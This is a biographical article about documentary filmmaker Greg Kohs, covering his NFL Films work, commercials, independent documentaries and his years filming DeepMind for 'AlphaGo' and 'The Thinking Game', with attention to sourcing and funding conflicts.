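# Greg Kohs: the documentary filmmaker who chronicled DeepMind

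## Training, football films and commercials

Greg Kohs is an American director of documentaries and television commercials. Between 2016 and 2024 he filmed inside DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, and made two feature documentaries there, "AlphaGo" (2017) and "The Thinking Game" (2024). He started filming before anyone knew whether the research would work, so his footage includes meetings, doubts and setbacks that don't appear in scientific papers. By January 2026 "The Thinking Game" had nearly 300 million views on YouTube, according to The Express Tribune's *Inside the AI lab that made history* (2026). Kohs still works on other subjects. Mountainfilm's festival biography, *Greg Kohs*, lists his film "Oxbow" in the festival's 2026 programme and "The A-Word" as a 2026 premiere at the Tribeca festival.

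Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the company in 2014, and it has been called Google DeepMind since 2023. Its stated aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of mental tasks. In March 2016, AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul. Another DeepMind program, AlphaFold, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, a problem biologists had worked on for about fifty years. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. He was chief executive throughout the years Kohs filmed. On 5 August 2026, he left that role to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company,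 as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations.

### South Bend

Kohs comes from Detroit and graduated in 1988 from the University of Notre Dame in South Bend, Indiana. He majored in American studies, according to *Greg Kohs*, a 2015 profile by the university. SHOOT, a trade publication for the advertising-film business, gave his degree as history in a profile from around the end of 2001. But SHOOT had given it as American studies a few months earlier, and the university's account is probably more reliable.

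He started in still photography before moving to film. As a student he freelanced for sports publications, including Sports Illustrated and, according to the advertising-industry directory AdForum, Sporting News. He also took pictures for Notre Dame's athletic department, according to a profile by Carol Schaal in Notre Dame Magazine. After graduating he worked at WNDU, the local NBC affiliate, where he wrote, directed and produced promos for the station's programmes. He also directed projects for Golden Dome Productions in South Bend.

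Late one night after work, Kohs saw a documentary about a football playoff game in which Navy SEALs jumped from a plane to deliver the ball. He told SHOOT in 2001 that this was "a goose bump moment" and that he wanted to learn how to create one. More than a decade later he told a similar story for VanAirsdale's *NFL Films and the Magic of Seeing Sports*, an essay prompted by the death of Steve Sabol, the head of NFL Films. Kohs could not remember watching the company's work as a child. After seeing that one programme, he found out who had made it and told Sabol that he wanted to come and learn to make a goose bump. The 2026 festival biography still credits him with a "unique ability to create goosebumps".

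NFL Films hired Kohs about a year after he graduated, and he moved east to work at its base in Mount Laurel, New Jersey. According to VanAirsdale, he worked there from 1990 to 2000.

### NFL Films

NFL Films is the production company of the National Football League, the top professional league in American football. Its founder, Ed Sabol, was a coat salesman who filmed his son's school games as a hobby. Kendle (2022), in *Turning Lens On Man Behind Cameras For NFL*, tells how Sabol won the right to film the 1962 championship game by offering $3,000, double the previous year's accepted bid, and promising eight cameras instead of four, with slow motion and colour film. Two years later he persuaded the league and its 14 team owners to buy his company, partly to promote the game and preserve its history.

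Sabol divided the camera work into three jobs. The "Tree" filmed the whole field from a fixed camera high above the 50-yard line. The "Mole" carried a handheld camera at field level and shot close-ups of faces, hands and the spinning ball. The "Weasel" also carried a handheld camera but roamed every level of the stadium, looking for anything unusual.

The Express Tribune, retelling a Wall Street Journal article by Ben Cohen, describes Kohs as the "weasel cam" operator, who scurried around stadiums looking for emotional moments away from the field. The job has no fixed position or shot list. While other cameras follow the ball, the operator has to guess where somebody is about to feel something, get there in time, and keep filming without directing anyone. That experience probably helped Kohs when he later spent years in a research laboratory, where the decisive events happen on screens and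 a camera can mostly record only people waiting for a result.

The weasel's footage made sense only alongside the other camera operators' footage. Film crews cannot control a football game, and most of the game is pauses, so NFL Films told its stories by selecting shots, varying their speed and adding sound. *Behind the Scenes of NFL Films* (Luzi, 2011) describes a typical crew of about three camera operators per game, with at least one high-speed camera for slow motion. They shot on 16-millimetre film long after live television had switched to high-definition video, and as of 2007 they used some 12,000 feet of it per game. Editors in New Jersey then cut the game down to a short narrative of struggle or success and added orchestral music, grave narration and any available sound from microphones worn by players and coaches.

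One shot, from after Kohs had left, shows the technique well. In February 2008, with 35 seconds left in Super Bowl XLII, the league's championship game, the New York Giants were about to beat the undefeated New England Patriots. Cameraman Donald Marx was crouching in the corner of the end zone, the scoring area. According to VanAirsdale's reconstruction, Marx zoomed in on the quarterback, Eli Manning, about 40 yards away. When Manning threw, Marx kept the ball in such a tight close-up that he no longer knew where any of the players were or whether one was about to run into him. As the ball came towards him, he gradually zoomed out and shifted focus to show Plaxico Burress making the winning catch some 15 yards in front of the lens. Marx was shooting at 120 frames a second and film plays back at 24, so six seconds of football became half a minute on screen.

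Until the frame widens, viewers of that shot cannot tell whether anyone will be there to catch the ball, and the slow motion prolongs the wait. Some fans complained that they could not see what had happened, and Marx answered that other angles showed it. One of these, from a camera assigned to a single player, followed the beaten defender, Ellis Hobbs, back to his bench, so the footage showed his defeat as well as the triumph. Jonathan Hock, a documentary director who began as an editor at NFL Films, told VanAirsdale that the core of the method was "empathy for the subject of the film", a person struggling towards a goal, and that people who praise the music and the slow motion miss this.

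Hock was a former employee speaking fondly just after Sabol's death. The league, which owned the company, also had an interest in how the stories came out. VanAirsdale, an admirer, accepts that the company owed its success above all to promoting and selling the league, and adds that the commissioner's office routinely reviewed its footage for infractions worth a fine or a warning. Steve Sabol was open about the romance in the work, and Luzi quotes him calling his staff historians, storytellers and "mythmakers". So Kohs learned documentary filmmaking at a company that had close access to its subject because the subject owned it, and he worked on films that could be beautifully made and still serve that owner. Critics would later raise the same problem with "The Thinking Game", which Google paid for.

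Kohs told SHOOT that the producers at NFL Films were "one-man shows" who each wrote the script, edited the pictures and saw the film through to completion. He compared the job to film school, except that the assignments aired on national television every week. He followed the Green Bay Packers for five seasons, filmed ten Super Bowls and assembled films from other people's footage. He also occasionally made documentaries for outside customers, including one for a Harley-Davidson anniversary. The Turner Classic Movies filmography *Greg Kohs* lists him as cinematographer on "Joe Montana: The Fire Inside" (1995) and "NFL Head Coach: The Man Behind the Men" (1996), and as a segment producer on "Football America" (1996).

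The company encouraged risk. Each year, Sabol gave a prize to the camera operator whose bold attempt at a shot had failed most spectacularly. Kohs never won it, though he told VanAirsdale, "I tried."

Kohs won Emmys, the main American television awards. Notre Dame Magazine and the University of Notre Dame both credit him with ten from his years at NFL Films, and SHOOT's *Filmmaker is a 10-time NATAS Sports Emmy winner* identifies them as Sports Emmys from the National Academy of Television Arts and Sciences. None of these profiles names a winning programme or a year. Alumni magazines and trade notices tend to take such figures from the subject or his agents, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Still, the number is plausible for someone at NFL Films. Kendle counts 52 Emmys for the company between 1978, when it won its first, and 1995, and VanAirsdale puts Steve Sabol's total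 at 35. Personal totals run so high because several people can share an award for one programme.

### Commercials

Kohs moved into advertising gradually while still at NFL Films. From about 1996, as the company's commercial division grew, he took on more promos and sponsored shorts. He told SHOOT that he preferred editing his own footage to working with game footage, and that this drew him towards stories that were not wholly about sport. An early example was "This Week in Pee Wee Football" (1995), 18 short documentary-style episodes about a team of eight-year-olds. Nike presented the series through its advertising agency, Wieden+Kennedy, and some of Kohs's promos ran during the 1996 Super Bowl. Two decades before he first filmed at DeepMind, Kohs was making what the advertising industry now calls branded content, films that a company pays for to present itself or its causes, often in documentary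 style.

Kohs then began to get work outside NFL Films. Greg Lotus, a producer at the agency McCann-Erickson, liked the league's weekend films and called the company. On the strength of Kohs's reel, Lotus hired him for a Canadian MasterCard advertisement about devoted fans of small-town junior hockey. NFL Films then lent Kohs to the production company @radical.media for a Nike golf advertisement. In 2001 he joined @radical.media and began working on commercials full-time. He told SHOOT that he had been "very happy at NFL Films" and described leaving as a career move.

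His first big job there was to film five advertisements for MasterCard's "Priceless" campaign, spread over the 2001 baseball season, in which two young fans drive an old van to all 30 major-league stadiums. Actors played the fans, and the agency had planned the spots in advance, including the voiceover that adds up the cost of road maps and tickets, but Kohs rehearsed as little as he could. He filmed the actors' reactions when they first saw the "Green Monster", the outfield wall in Boston. In Seattle he asked a real player, Mike Cameron, to do what he normally did when a fan wanted an autograph, and filmed him signing one actor's shirt.

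Kohs's publicity describes this style as "captured not contrived", a phrase that recurs in SHOOT, AdForum and the Mountainfilm biography. The MasterCard films were partly contrived, since an advertising agency invented the journey, but the surprise on people's faces was, as far as anyone can tell, real. The phrase refers to how Kohs gets a performance or a reaction, not to who chose the story or what the client wanted from it.

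Over the following years he directed commercials around the world, several of them in Cape Town. shots' *Filmmaker Greg Kohs scores a touchdown at Backyard*, a trade notice of his move from @radical.media to the production company Backyard, lists Google, Apple, MasterCard, Tostitos, Titleist and EA Sports among his clients. He later left Backyard for Chelsea Pictures, and by then his clients also included Nike and Disney. Much of this work was closer to short documentary than to ordinary 30-second spots. For Google he made "Perfection", a web film about a Louisiana schoolteacher who learns everything about baseball to win a million dollars by pitching a perfect game in a video game. For Nike and the cancer charity Livestrong he filmed a series on cancer survivors. One of them, the sled dog racer Lance Mackey, became the subject of his documentary "The Great Alone" (2015).

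Apple commissioned Kohs to make a short film about its chief executive, Tim Cook, and his advocacy of human rights. For it, Kohs interviewed Fred Gray, Rosa Parks's lawyer, and the next day visited John Lewis, the congressman and civil rights leader. He described such work to Notre Dame Magazine as "a nice balance of commerce and creative". The Apple film is perhaps the closest of his earlier works to the DeepMind films, since it too was a portrait of a technology executive with a cause, and the executive's company was the client.

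Kohs's work for Google helped lead to his DeepMind films. Gary Krieg, who produced both films, had met Kohs on Nike commercials. Krieg was at Google Creative Lab, Google's in-house studio, when DeepMind asked it for a camera crew. In a 2025 Ain't It Cool News interview, *THE THINKING GAME Streams this Friday*, he recalled that Kohs had already worked for the studio and that "we knew he was a trusted filmmaker".

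Around 2000, Kohs turned down an offer to direct a studio comedy with a major star. He explained in Notre Dame Magazine that the "entertainment industry grid" held little appeal and that he valued time at home. The magazine does not name the film, but Ain't It Cool News identifies it as "Joe Dirt" and dates the refusal to 2000. That date fits the magazine's "about 15 years ago", in a profile written after "The Great Alone" had reached festivals. "Joe Dirt" is probably right, but the title comes from the interviewer's introduction, not from Kohs's quoted answers, and the same introduction wrongly calls the investor Peter Thiel a founder of DeepMind. By the time of the offer, Kohs had met the married couple, a Neil Diamond tribute act from Wisconsin, whose story became "Song Sung Blue" (2008), and he wanted to make that film more.

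## The independent documentaries and Reel As Dirt

Thompson (2008), in *'Song Sung Blue' sprung from a biker convention*, reported that Kohs's music video for Adam Sandler's song "The Lonesome Kicker" led to an offer to direct the comedy he turned down around 2000. Kohs refused because the broad humour didn't feel right to him. Sandler later dropped out too, and the project became "Joe Dirt", which confirms the title Ain't It Cool News gave.

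### "Song Sung Blue"

Kohs came across the subject of his first feature by accident. Around 1998, a couple of years before he left NFL Films, he was filming for Harley-Davidson at a motorcycle convention in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, when he and his crew heard "Sweet Caroline" above the crowd. They were convinced that Neil Diamond himself was singing. Diamond had given the first concert Kohs ever attended, at the age of 11. Kohs told Thompson that they "went hauling off across the fairground."

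The singer was Mike Sardina, who performed as Lightning. His wife, Claire, was Thunder. He sang Diamond's songs and she sang Patsy Cline's. They were famous enough in Milwaukee to sell out their bookings, but they seldom played further away than Chicago. They once appeared with the rock band Pearl Jam before about 30,000 people at Summerfest, the city's music festival, and the band's singer, Eddie Vedder, joined them for "Forever in Blue Jeans". Claire lost her left leg below the knee after an out-of-control car hit her in front of their house. Within a few years a second car ran into the house.

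Kohs started filming the couple immediately and continued for eight years, without knowing how the story would end. He was in their home often enough to film family fights. To cover the years before he met them, he used their home videos, television reports and newspaper clippings. Notre Dame Magazine describes the project as a ten-year journey, which would fit eight years of filming if editing and getting the film shown took the other two. Kohs paid for it himself while continuing to direct commercials, and he told the magazine that this was "very stressful".

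He also took a legal risk that could have lost him most of a decade's work. A filmmaker needs permission to use a song even when someone other than the original artist sings it, and a documentary about a Neil Diamond tribute act needs Neil Diamond songs. By his own account, Kohs was still seeking Diamond's approval when the film was due to open in January 2008 at Slamdance, a festival for independent films in Park City, Utah. The organisers postponed the premiere by several days. Vedder helped approach Diamond, who agreed, and the film premiered on 23 January.

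"Song Sung Blue" won both the jury prize and the audience award for documentaries at Slamdance. It later won at festivals in Chicago, Atlanta, Philadelphia and Sydney, among others, but no distributor bought it. Roger Ebert, then the best-known film critic in the United States, gave it three stars and called it "superb". He compared it to "Hoop Dreams", the 1994 documentary about two young basketball players, saying that both films were possible only because their makers had bet on an unknown outcome. He urged distributors to ask for a copy, and in 2010 he showed the film at his own festival, Ebertfest.

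Some critics were harder on the Sardinas. The Melbourne film festival, MIFF, advertised the film as a tragicomic look at "the delusion of celebrity" and quoted the trade paper Variety on its "dysfunction and delusion". Thompson thought that Kohs had left viewers to decide whether the couple were following a dream or selfishly clinging to a false hope of wider fame. But Kohs told Thompson that he felt a connection with their ambition and persistence, and in 2025 he told Ain't It Cool News that he had made the film "in hopes of helping this couple". That makes it harder to explain the warmth of his later films about DeepMind by Google's money alone, since he was just as warm towards two bar singers in a film he paid for himself.

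### "The Great Alone"

Lance Mackey was a sled dog racer from Alaska. His father, Dick, helped found the Iditarod, a race of about 1,000 miles across the state, and won it in 1978. A half-brother, Rick, won it in 1983. Lance had surgery and radiation for throat cancer in 2001. From 2007 to 2010, he became the first person to win the race four years in a row.

Kohs met Mackey while making the short films on cancer survivors for Nike and Livestrong. Notre Dame Magazine dates the meeting to 2007 and the University of Notre Dame to 2008. The later date better fits the university's statement that the feature took seven years to make and premiered in 2015. Kohs told the magazine that he saw "a much bigger story than what 90 seconds could do". Much of that story had nothing to do with cancer, and Kohs was interested in Mackey's difficult relationship with his father.

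Another filmmaker already held the rights to Mackey's story. Once they became available, Kohs spent about three years persuading Mackey to trust him with it. Mackey agreed at the end of 2012, and by January 2013 Kohs was filming in Alaska. This time he had outside investors. According to Milwaukee Magazine's *'Great Alone' Director Leaps From Lambeau to Alaska*, he took a crew of five, including the cinematographer Ross Riege. DOC NYC's *The Great Alone* lists Jonathan Hock, the former NFL Films editor, as his fellow producer.

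The shoot lasted two months and included two weeks on the trail of the 2013 Iditarod. In Iditarod's *The Great Alone, a film about Lance Mackey by Greg Kohs*, a photographer writing for the race's website remembered often running into Kohs along the route because both were looking for an internet connection. The working title was "Lance". Mackey, well past his best years, raced poorly, but Kohs avoided having to end with that race by alternating between it and Mackey's life from childhood, building towards the four championships. Viewers watch an ageing racer struggle while the younger one is on his way to winning. Dick Mackey admits on camera that he knew his dogs better than his children. At the first Alaskan screening, family members who had spent years apart stood together on stage.

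The film, which took seven years of work, won the jury prize in the documentary competition at the 2015 Seattle International Film Festival. The prize came with $2,500, according to SIFF's announcement of its 2015 awards. The film also won the top prize at the Banff Mountain Film and Book Festival in Canada that year. Cory Richards, a jury member, praised its "raw vulnerability" in Banff Centre's *The Great Alone takes the Grand Prize* (2015).

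Audiences at these screenings kept asking Mackey whether he would race again. During the 2015 Iditarod he had told a television crew, close to tears, that he couldn't do it any more. Poor circulation had left his hands so useless in the cold that he couldn't put protective booties on his dogs, and his brother Jason stayed with him at the back of the field to help. After one screening that ended in a standing ovation, his answer changed. Kohs told Caldwell (2016), an Anchorage reporter, that he wasn't sure how much the film had to do with it, since Mackey might have decided beforehand. Mackey entered the 2016 race but did not finish.

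Mackey was in remission in the university's 2015 profile, but his later years were much sadder. He returned to the Iditarod in 2019 and came 26th. In 2020 he carried his mother's ashes to the finish line, but the organisers disqualified him after he tested positive for methamphetamine, and he went into rehab. His partner, Jenne Smith, died in an accident a few months later. In 2021 he announced that he had cancer again, according to KTOO's *Legendary Alaska musher Lance Mackey dies at 52* (2022). He died on 7 September 2022. In a statement for Thiessen's (2022) obituary, *Cancer claims 4-time Iditarod champion Lance Mackey*, Kohs compared him to the homemade pies that villagers in Takotna serve to passing racers, with a dinged tin and an imperfect crust. The film's account of a man who lost nearly everything and came back was true when Kohs finished it, but it doesn't cover these later years.

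### How Kohs wins a subject's trust

Both films began with a paid job. Kohs heard Mike Sardina while working for Harley-Davidson, and Nike and Livestrong paid for his first days with Mackey. Each time, he decided that the commission had covered only a small part of the story and went back without the client. He later stayed on at DeepMind in a similar way after a short assignment from Google Creative Lab, though in that case the client remained involved.

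He took his time with both subjects, though at different stages. He filmed the Sardinas from the first day and let trust grow over eight years of visits. Mackey would not agree to a feature until he trusted Kohs, so most of the waiting came before the shoot, which was quick. The university's profile says that Kohs "will wait as long as it takes". A small crew makes this kind of waiting affordable and helps people forget the camera, or at least put up with it during a quarrel or a bad race.

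Kohs looks for feeling first and adds information where the story needs it. "I want people to connect in some way," he told Notre Dame Magazine. His interest in Mackey's father illustrates this approach, since a film organised around the facts of the Iditarod or cancer treatment might have given Dick Mackey only a few minutes. Critics have questioned the approach more when the subject is a science or an industry, where viewers may need the information to judge what they are told.

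Kohs's motto, which he quotes as "You'll get there faster going slower", comes from Mike Sardina. Milwaukee Magazine applied a version of it to "The Great Alone". Kohs admits that he did not always choose the pace, telling Ain't It Cool News that he had always worked "off the grid", outside the norms of the film industry, and that this had made everything harder and slower.

Nearly everything known about how Kohs won over his subjects comes from Kohs himself. Their actions afterwards are better evidence. Claire Sardina gave interviews at Slamdance when the film opened, and Mackey went to screenings and answered audience questions. If they had felt used, they would probably have stayed away, particularly since neither film is flattering throughout.

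### Reel As Dirt

Reel As Dirt is Kohs's production company. American Film Showcase, a US government programme that presents American films abroad, describes it as the company through which he tells stories of real people, "particularly individuals who doggedly chase their passions". When no distributor wanted "Song Sung Blue", Kohs rented it out through the Reel As Dirt website and mailed DVDs that he had burned himself. The site also carries his long account of how he made the film.

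More companies were involved in "The Great Alone." The production company Alkemy X is credited on it, and Prime Video lists Journeyman Pictures as the studio. Journeyman is a British documentary distributor, so it more likely sold the finished film than helped make it. In early 2016 Kohs was still arranging the digital release, which he hoped to have ready before that year's Iditarod.

The name Reel As Dirt therefore indicates little about who paid for a film. Kohs financed "Song Sung Blue" himself and raised money from investors for "The Great Alone". He told Notre Dame Magazine that he had benefited "way more in my soul than in my bank account" from such work. He made his living from commercials, and without that income he could hardly have afforded to wait for Mackey.

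### The Hollywood versions

Kohs had once imagined "Song Sung Blue" as a scripted Hollywood film, but executives laughed him out of their offices, according to his interviewer at Ain't It Cool News. Craig Brewer, the director of "Hustle & Flow", saw the documentary at the Indie Memphis festival in 2008 and says he was one of three people in the audience. He ordered a DVD from Kohs and showed the film to visitors at his house for years, he recalled in TechRadar's *Song Sung Blue documentary 'could have been its own fictional movie'*. Brewer had taken his own first feature around festivals without finding a buyer, and he saw Kohs as another "nobody's-giving-you-any-money" filmmaker.

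Brewer's feature, also called "Song Sung Blue", opened in the United States on 25 December 2025, with Hugh Jackman and Kate Hudson as the Sardinas. Diamond again allowed the use of his songs. The film cost about $30 million and took $58 million at the box office, a modest result because cinemas keep a large share of ticket sales. Rotten Tomatoes counted 77 per cent of reviews as positive, and Hudson received an Academy Award nomination for best actress.

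According to its credits, the feature is based on Kohs's documentary. The film database Unsub also lists him as an executive producer and "original film writer", but such databases make mistakes, so the producer credit is likely but not certain. Kohs told Ain't It Cool News that Brewer's script was "very close to the film" and that the Sardinas were finally getting the attention he had always wanted for them. Mike Sardina died before that attention came, and his death is near the end of Brewer's film. The remake helped the documentary, which viewers can now watch free on YouTube.

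"The Great Alone" may also become a feature film. John Sayles, the writer and director of "Passion Fish", has written a script based on it. In February 2025, Kohs called the script "wonderful" and said it was still in development.

### Other films

In 2014 Ted Mandell, who teaches film at Notre Dame, asked Kohs to direct a short about people attending their first football game there. A later conversation with Mandell gave Kohs the idea for a feature about Gerry Faust, the university's head coach from 1981 to 1985. Faust had won 174 games and lost 17 as a high school coach in Cincinnati, according to Notre Dame Athletics, but at the university he won only 30 and lost 26. Kohs was drawn to the devotion of Faust's former players, and told Notre Dame Magazine that Faust's greatest victory was winning hearts rather than games.

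The magazine reported around 2016 that the film, with the working title "Faust", was about two years from release. Faust has since died, and Mountainfilm's 2026 festival biography of Kohs doesn't list a film of that name. It does list "Blind Faith", "Cowtown" (shown at the festival in 2017) and "The Captain" (shown there in 2021). Kohs may have shelved the Faust project or released it under another title.

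Kohs's film about ageing, "The A-Word: The Future of Aging", had its world premiere on 5 June 2026 at the Tribeca festival in New York, according to Ouch Magazine's *TRIBECA 2026 Slate* (2026). Gary Krieg produced it, as he did both DeepMind films. The film follows Celine Halioua, chief executive of the San Francisco start-up Loyal, as she tries to win US approval for a drug to extend the healthy lives of dogs. Kohs alternates her story with that of George Betke, an 87-year-old widower in Maine, and his elderly rescue dog, Monica.

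The film opens with Betke and Monica, before any scientist explains anything. Taylor (2026), in *The A Word*, found this more effective than a laboratory demonstration, but thought Kohs skimmed over some of the harder economic questions about longer lives. VIMooZ's *The A-Word* (2026) quotes other reviewers who complained of too many experts and of obviously AI-generated images in the background footage and scientific animations. The complaint about AI-generated images is awkward for Kohs, whose publicity promises work that is "captured not contrived".

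Halioua's company, Loyal, also stands to gain from a sympathetic portrait, as DeepMind did. The credits in Passafiume's festival programme note, *The A-Word*, list no funder, so they don't show whether Loyal or anyone else with a stake in longevity drugs helped pay for the film.

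## How DeepMind came to let him film

Kohs first went to DeepMind to record an event. Early in 2016, as DeepMind prepared for AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Hassabis asked Google Creative Lab, which had the same owner, whether it could send a camera crew to Seoul. Krieg, then at Creative Lab, told this story to Ain't It Cool News in February 2025. Kohs was part of the same interview and did not contradict him.

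The studio already knew Kohs from earlier jobs, and his connection with Google probably went back several years. His AdForum biography, which calls "Song Sung Blue" (2008) a recent release, already lists Google as a client. Kohs had needed about three years to persuade Lance Mackey to make a feature, but he didn't have to wait like that at DeepMind because people at Google could vouch for him.

### London and Seoul

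Hassabis had asked for coverage of the match, but Krieg and his colleagues thought Kohs should also film in London in the weeks before it. They wanted to capture "code lock", when engineers stop changing a program so that the version that plays is the one they have tested.

The London footage gave the film much of its suspense. *The Strange Beauty of 'AlphaGo'*, Crosbie's report on the premiere, describes engineers worrying about a bug that could send the program's decision-making out of control. The match was only days away, too soon for them to fix it. In Seoul, AlphaGo won the first three games, which decided the match. In the fourth, on 13 March, Lee played a move that the program had given a one-in-10,000 chance. AlphaGo began making mistakes and lost. Kohs had already filmed the engineers dreading something like this, which a crew that went only to Seoul would have missed.

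Krieg told Ain't It Cool News that "by day two in Seoul" they knew they had a feature film. He may have meant the second day of the match, when AlphaGo played its startling 37th move, or the crew's second day in the city. Kohs put the moment later, at Lee's victory in the fourth game. "That's when I knew I really had a film," he said when answering questions after the premiere in 2017. The two men may also have been remembering different things. A producer has to decide early whether to film more than the games, while a director needs a change in the story, and AlphaGo had won every game until Lee's victory. Kohs's memory was fresher, since he was speaking 13 months after the match and Krieg almost nine years after it.

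Kohs had known nothing about Go or AlphaGo. He told Jackson Wild, which runs a festival of nature and science films, that this helped because it let him approach the games and interviews with "pure curiosity". He was attracted by how big an upset an AlphaGo win would be, since experts had thought a program that could compete with a top professional was at least ten years away. He also compared the match to his time at NFL Films, where he could see the drama on the field and had access to the people off it.

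The American Go Association (2017) picked out several shots that show this training. In one, Lee's fingers tap as he considers a move. In another, filmed from above and at a distance, he smokes alone on an empty terrace while AlphaGo plays move 37 back at the board. Kohs also filmed in the room where DeepMind's staff watched the program's estimate of its chances of winning. An NFL Films "weasel" would have looked for similar shots, since most of these show people away from the main action and reacting to it.

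### The Manhattan Project question

Ben Cohen gave another account of Kohs's access in The Wall Street Journal in January 2026. As The Express Tribune retold it, Hassabis approached Kohs nearly ten years earlier and asked how one would document a scientific turning point comparable to the Manhattan Project. Hassabis then gave him extraordinary access to DeepMind.

Krieg's and Cohen's accounts probably concern different invitations. Krieg remembered Hassabis asking a studio for any available crew, whereas in Cohen's account he puts a question about the Manhattan Project to Kohs himself. Kohs told Ain't It Cool News that making "AlphaGo" was "our first introduction to Demis Hassabis", so Hassabis can hardly have used the question to recruit him for it. The Express Tribune also says DeepMind first invited Kohs to film AlphaGo for the archive, and gave him wider clearance once that film had established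 trust. Hassabis most likely asked the question during or after the first film, with a longer record of the laboratory in mind.

On this reading, Krieg's account explains why the first crew was Kohs's. It doesn't explain why Hassabis wanted a camera in the building for years when there was no match to film, but the Manhattan Project question does. A Go match has a date, a venue and a winner, but nobody could have told Kohs in advance when, or whether, a research project would succeed. The comparison also flattered everyone involved, because it assumed that DeepMind was making history and that Kohs would be the one to record it.

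Kohs described the longer project as partly his own idea. He said that after they began following AlphaGo, he and Krieg "took up a mission to continue documenting" the different lines of research at DeepMind. Both sides may well have wanted to continue, and Kohs's remark is compatible with Cohen's story if Kohs was already keen to stay when Hassabis asked him.

DeepMind also hired Across the Pond, an advertising agency, to make a short film about AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing millions of games against itself. The credits of the short, *AlphaZero*, list Kohs as director and camera operator and Krieg as producer. DeepMind first announced AlphaZero's chess results in December 2017, so this job came close to the start of the longer shoot or during it. Tom Dore, the agency's head of production, later became an executive producer of "The Thinking Game", and Steve Sander, who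 edited the short, also edited the feature. The agency became one of the feature's production companies, alongside Reel As Dirt and Cityspeak Films.

### Filming in the laboratory

Kohs said that he and Krieg had clearance to go anywhere in the laboratory during the longer shoot, but could not tell any research team what they had learned from another. According to The Express Tribune, his clearance covered secure areas that DeepMind kept hidden from some of its staff.

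The rule protected confidential research and probably made scientists more willing to talk on camera. It also limited what Kohs could ask. If one team told him that an unannounced result was important, he could not ask another team whether they agreed. He could compare what he had seen in different rooms only in his own head or, later, while editing. Kohs and Krieg did not tell Ain't It Cool News whether DeepMind could also remove scenes from the finished film.

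Much of the filming took place outside the laboratory. The Express Tribune describes Kohs filming Hassabis on his commutes and at home late at night, often between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m., alone with a camera and caffeine. The AlphaZero short had separate people for sound, focus and handling the footage. Kohs could work without them at night because he was his own cinematographer, and one person is easier to have in the house at that hour. But those scenes also depended on the willingness of Hassabis, who was both the main character and the head of the company, to let Kohs in.

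At the laboratory, Kohs found a group of "ragtag researchers" trying to predict the shapes of proteins. He and Krieg had no idea what that meant. They read about it and learned that whoever solved the problem might win a Nobel Prize, so they added a card with a drawing of a medal to the board they used to plan the film. To avoid jinxing the prize, they never used the word "Nobel" and called the card "ABBA", presumably because the pop group and the prize are both Swedish. When Hassabis asked about the card, they told him only that it was "ABBA".

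Kohs told this story four months after Hassabis won the prize, and people remember their lucky guesses more easily than their unlucky ones. Krieg was more cautious in the same interview, saying that on the first day with the AlphaFold team nobody expected a Nobel Prize, because the problem looked insurmountable and likely to take many years. Kohs agreed that he had filmed "more head-scratching" than anything else. Still, if the card went up when Kohs remembers, he and Krieg had a possible ending in mind long before they knew whether AlphaFold would work. They also had a reason to hope it would, regardless of who was paying them, because a prize would make a better film than another failed attempt.

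The card also helps to date the start of filming. Kohs said that it went up within the first year of filming and about six years before the prize, which Hassabis won in October 2024, and that points to 2018. The Express Tribune also dates the filmmakers' time among the researchers from 2018, and has it ending in 2024. The end date is less certain. Google describes "The Thinking Game" as "filmed over five years". Five years from 2018 would take the filming into 2023 and leave several months for editing before the premiere in June 2024, so the longer period may include the editing. Other descriptions also give five years, but some apply the figure to the whole making of the film, and their agreement adds little because they probably repeat the same publicity. Counting from the first visit in early 2016, Kohs and DeepMind had worked together, perhaps with breaks, for more than eight years by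 the premiere.

### "Why", not "how"

Kohs often did not understand what he was filming. He told Ain't It Cool News that he would hear a term during the day and look it up in his hotel room, or go back through the transcript of a meeting to work out what someone had said. His favourite request to scientists was "Explain it to me like a five-year-old," which he thought was about the level he had reached.

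He described another way around the difficulty in a statement for Elon University's *‘The Thinking Game’ award-winning documentary coming to Elon on Oct. 17*. A room full of scientists would sometimes fall silent for several minutes to think, and he learned to film their faces, looking for frustration, doubt, excitement or disappointment. He wrote that the jargon still went over his head, but "the raw emotions were undeniable". This is a sensible way to film people thinking, though viewers can't tell from someone's expression whether their idea is good.

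The filmmakers studied proteins so closely that their early cuts went "way too over the heads of our test audiences", as Kohs put it, and they had to take out much of the science. According to Krieg, Hassabis had told them early on, "Focus on why we're doing it, not how we're doing it." Krieg liked this advice because it made the film about people as much as about their work.

It is hard to tell how much the advice changed the film. Kohs had already put feeling before information in films about a sled dog racer and two bar singers, and the test audiences would have forced some of the cuts anyway. But the advice came from the person whose work the film was about. Companies most like to explain why they do their work, because the answer is usually their mission. Explaining how AlphaFold was made would have meant covering the data and methods it inherited from other scientists, as well as its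 limits.

The finished film moves from Hassabis's childhood in chess to his teenage work on the computer game "Theme Park", then through DeepMind's game-playing programs to AlphaFold. Its title comes from a 1986 BBC interview in which Hassabis, then nine, called chess "a good thinking game". The film includes AlphaGo's match against the Chinese champion Ke Jie, which followed its victory in Seoul. China cut the broadcast during the Ke Jie match.

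Kohs filmed for years and caught at least one scene that would have been hard to plan for. In a meeting, Hassabis casually suggests running AlphaFold on every known protein sequence and making the results public. DeepMind later released free predictions for about 200 million proteins. A crew that arrived after the decision could only have asked him to recall it. Hassabis knew he was being filmed, so the scene is better evidence of when he made the suggestion than of how he behaves in private.

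### Releases and audiences

"AlphaGo" had its world premiere on 21 April 2017 at the Tribeca festival in New York. Hassabis, Fan Hui and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, joined Kohs after the screening. Fan, the European champion, had lost to AlphaGo before the Seoul match and then advised the team. Four more festival screenings followed, then one in the Washington area to mark the opening of the National Go Center, an early sign of Go players' enthusiasm for the film.

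The festival's programme note (Hollander, 2017, *AlphaGo*) credits Kohs as director and cinematographer, Cindy Lee as editor, and the German composer Volker Bertelmann, known as Hauschka, with the music. Krieg, who had helped Google's studio choose Kohs while working there, produced the film with Josh Rosen and Kevin Proudfoot. The festival lists Robert Fernandez as the only executive producer, but the production company's own credits (Moxie Pictures, *AlphaGo*) add Dan Levinson.

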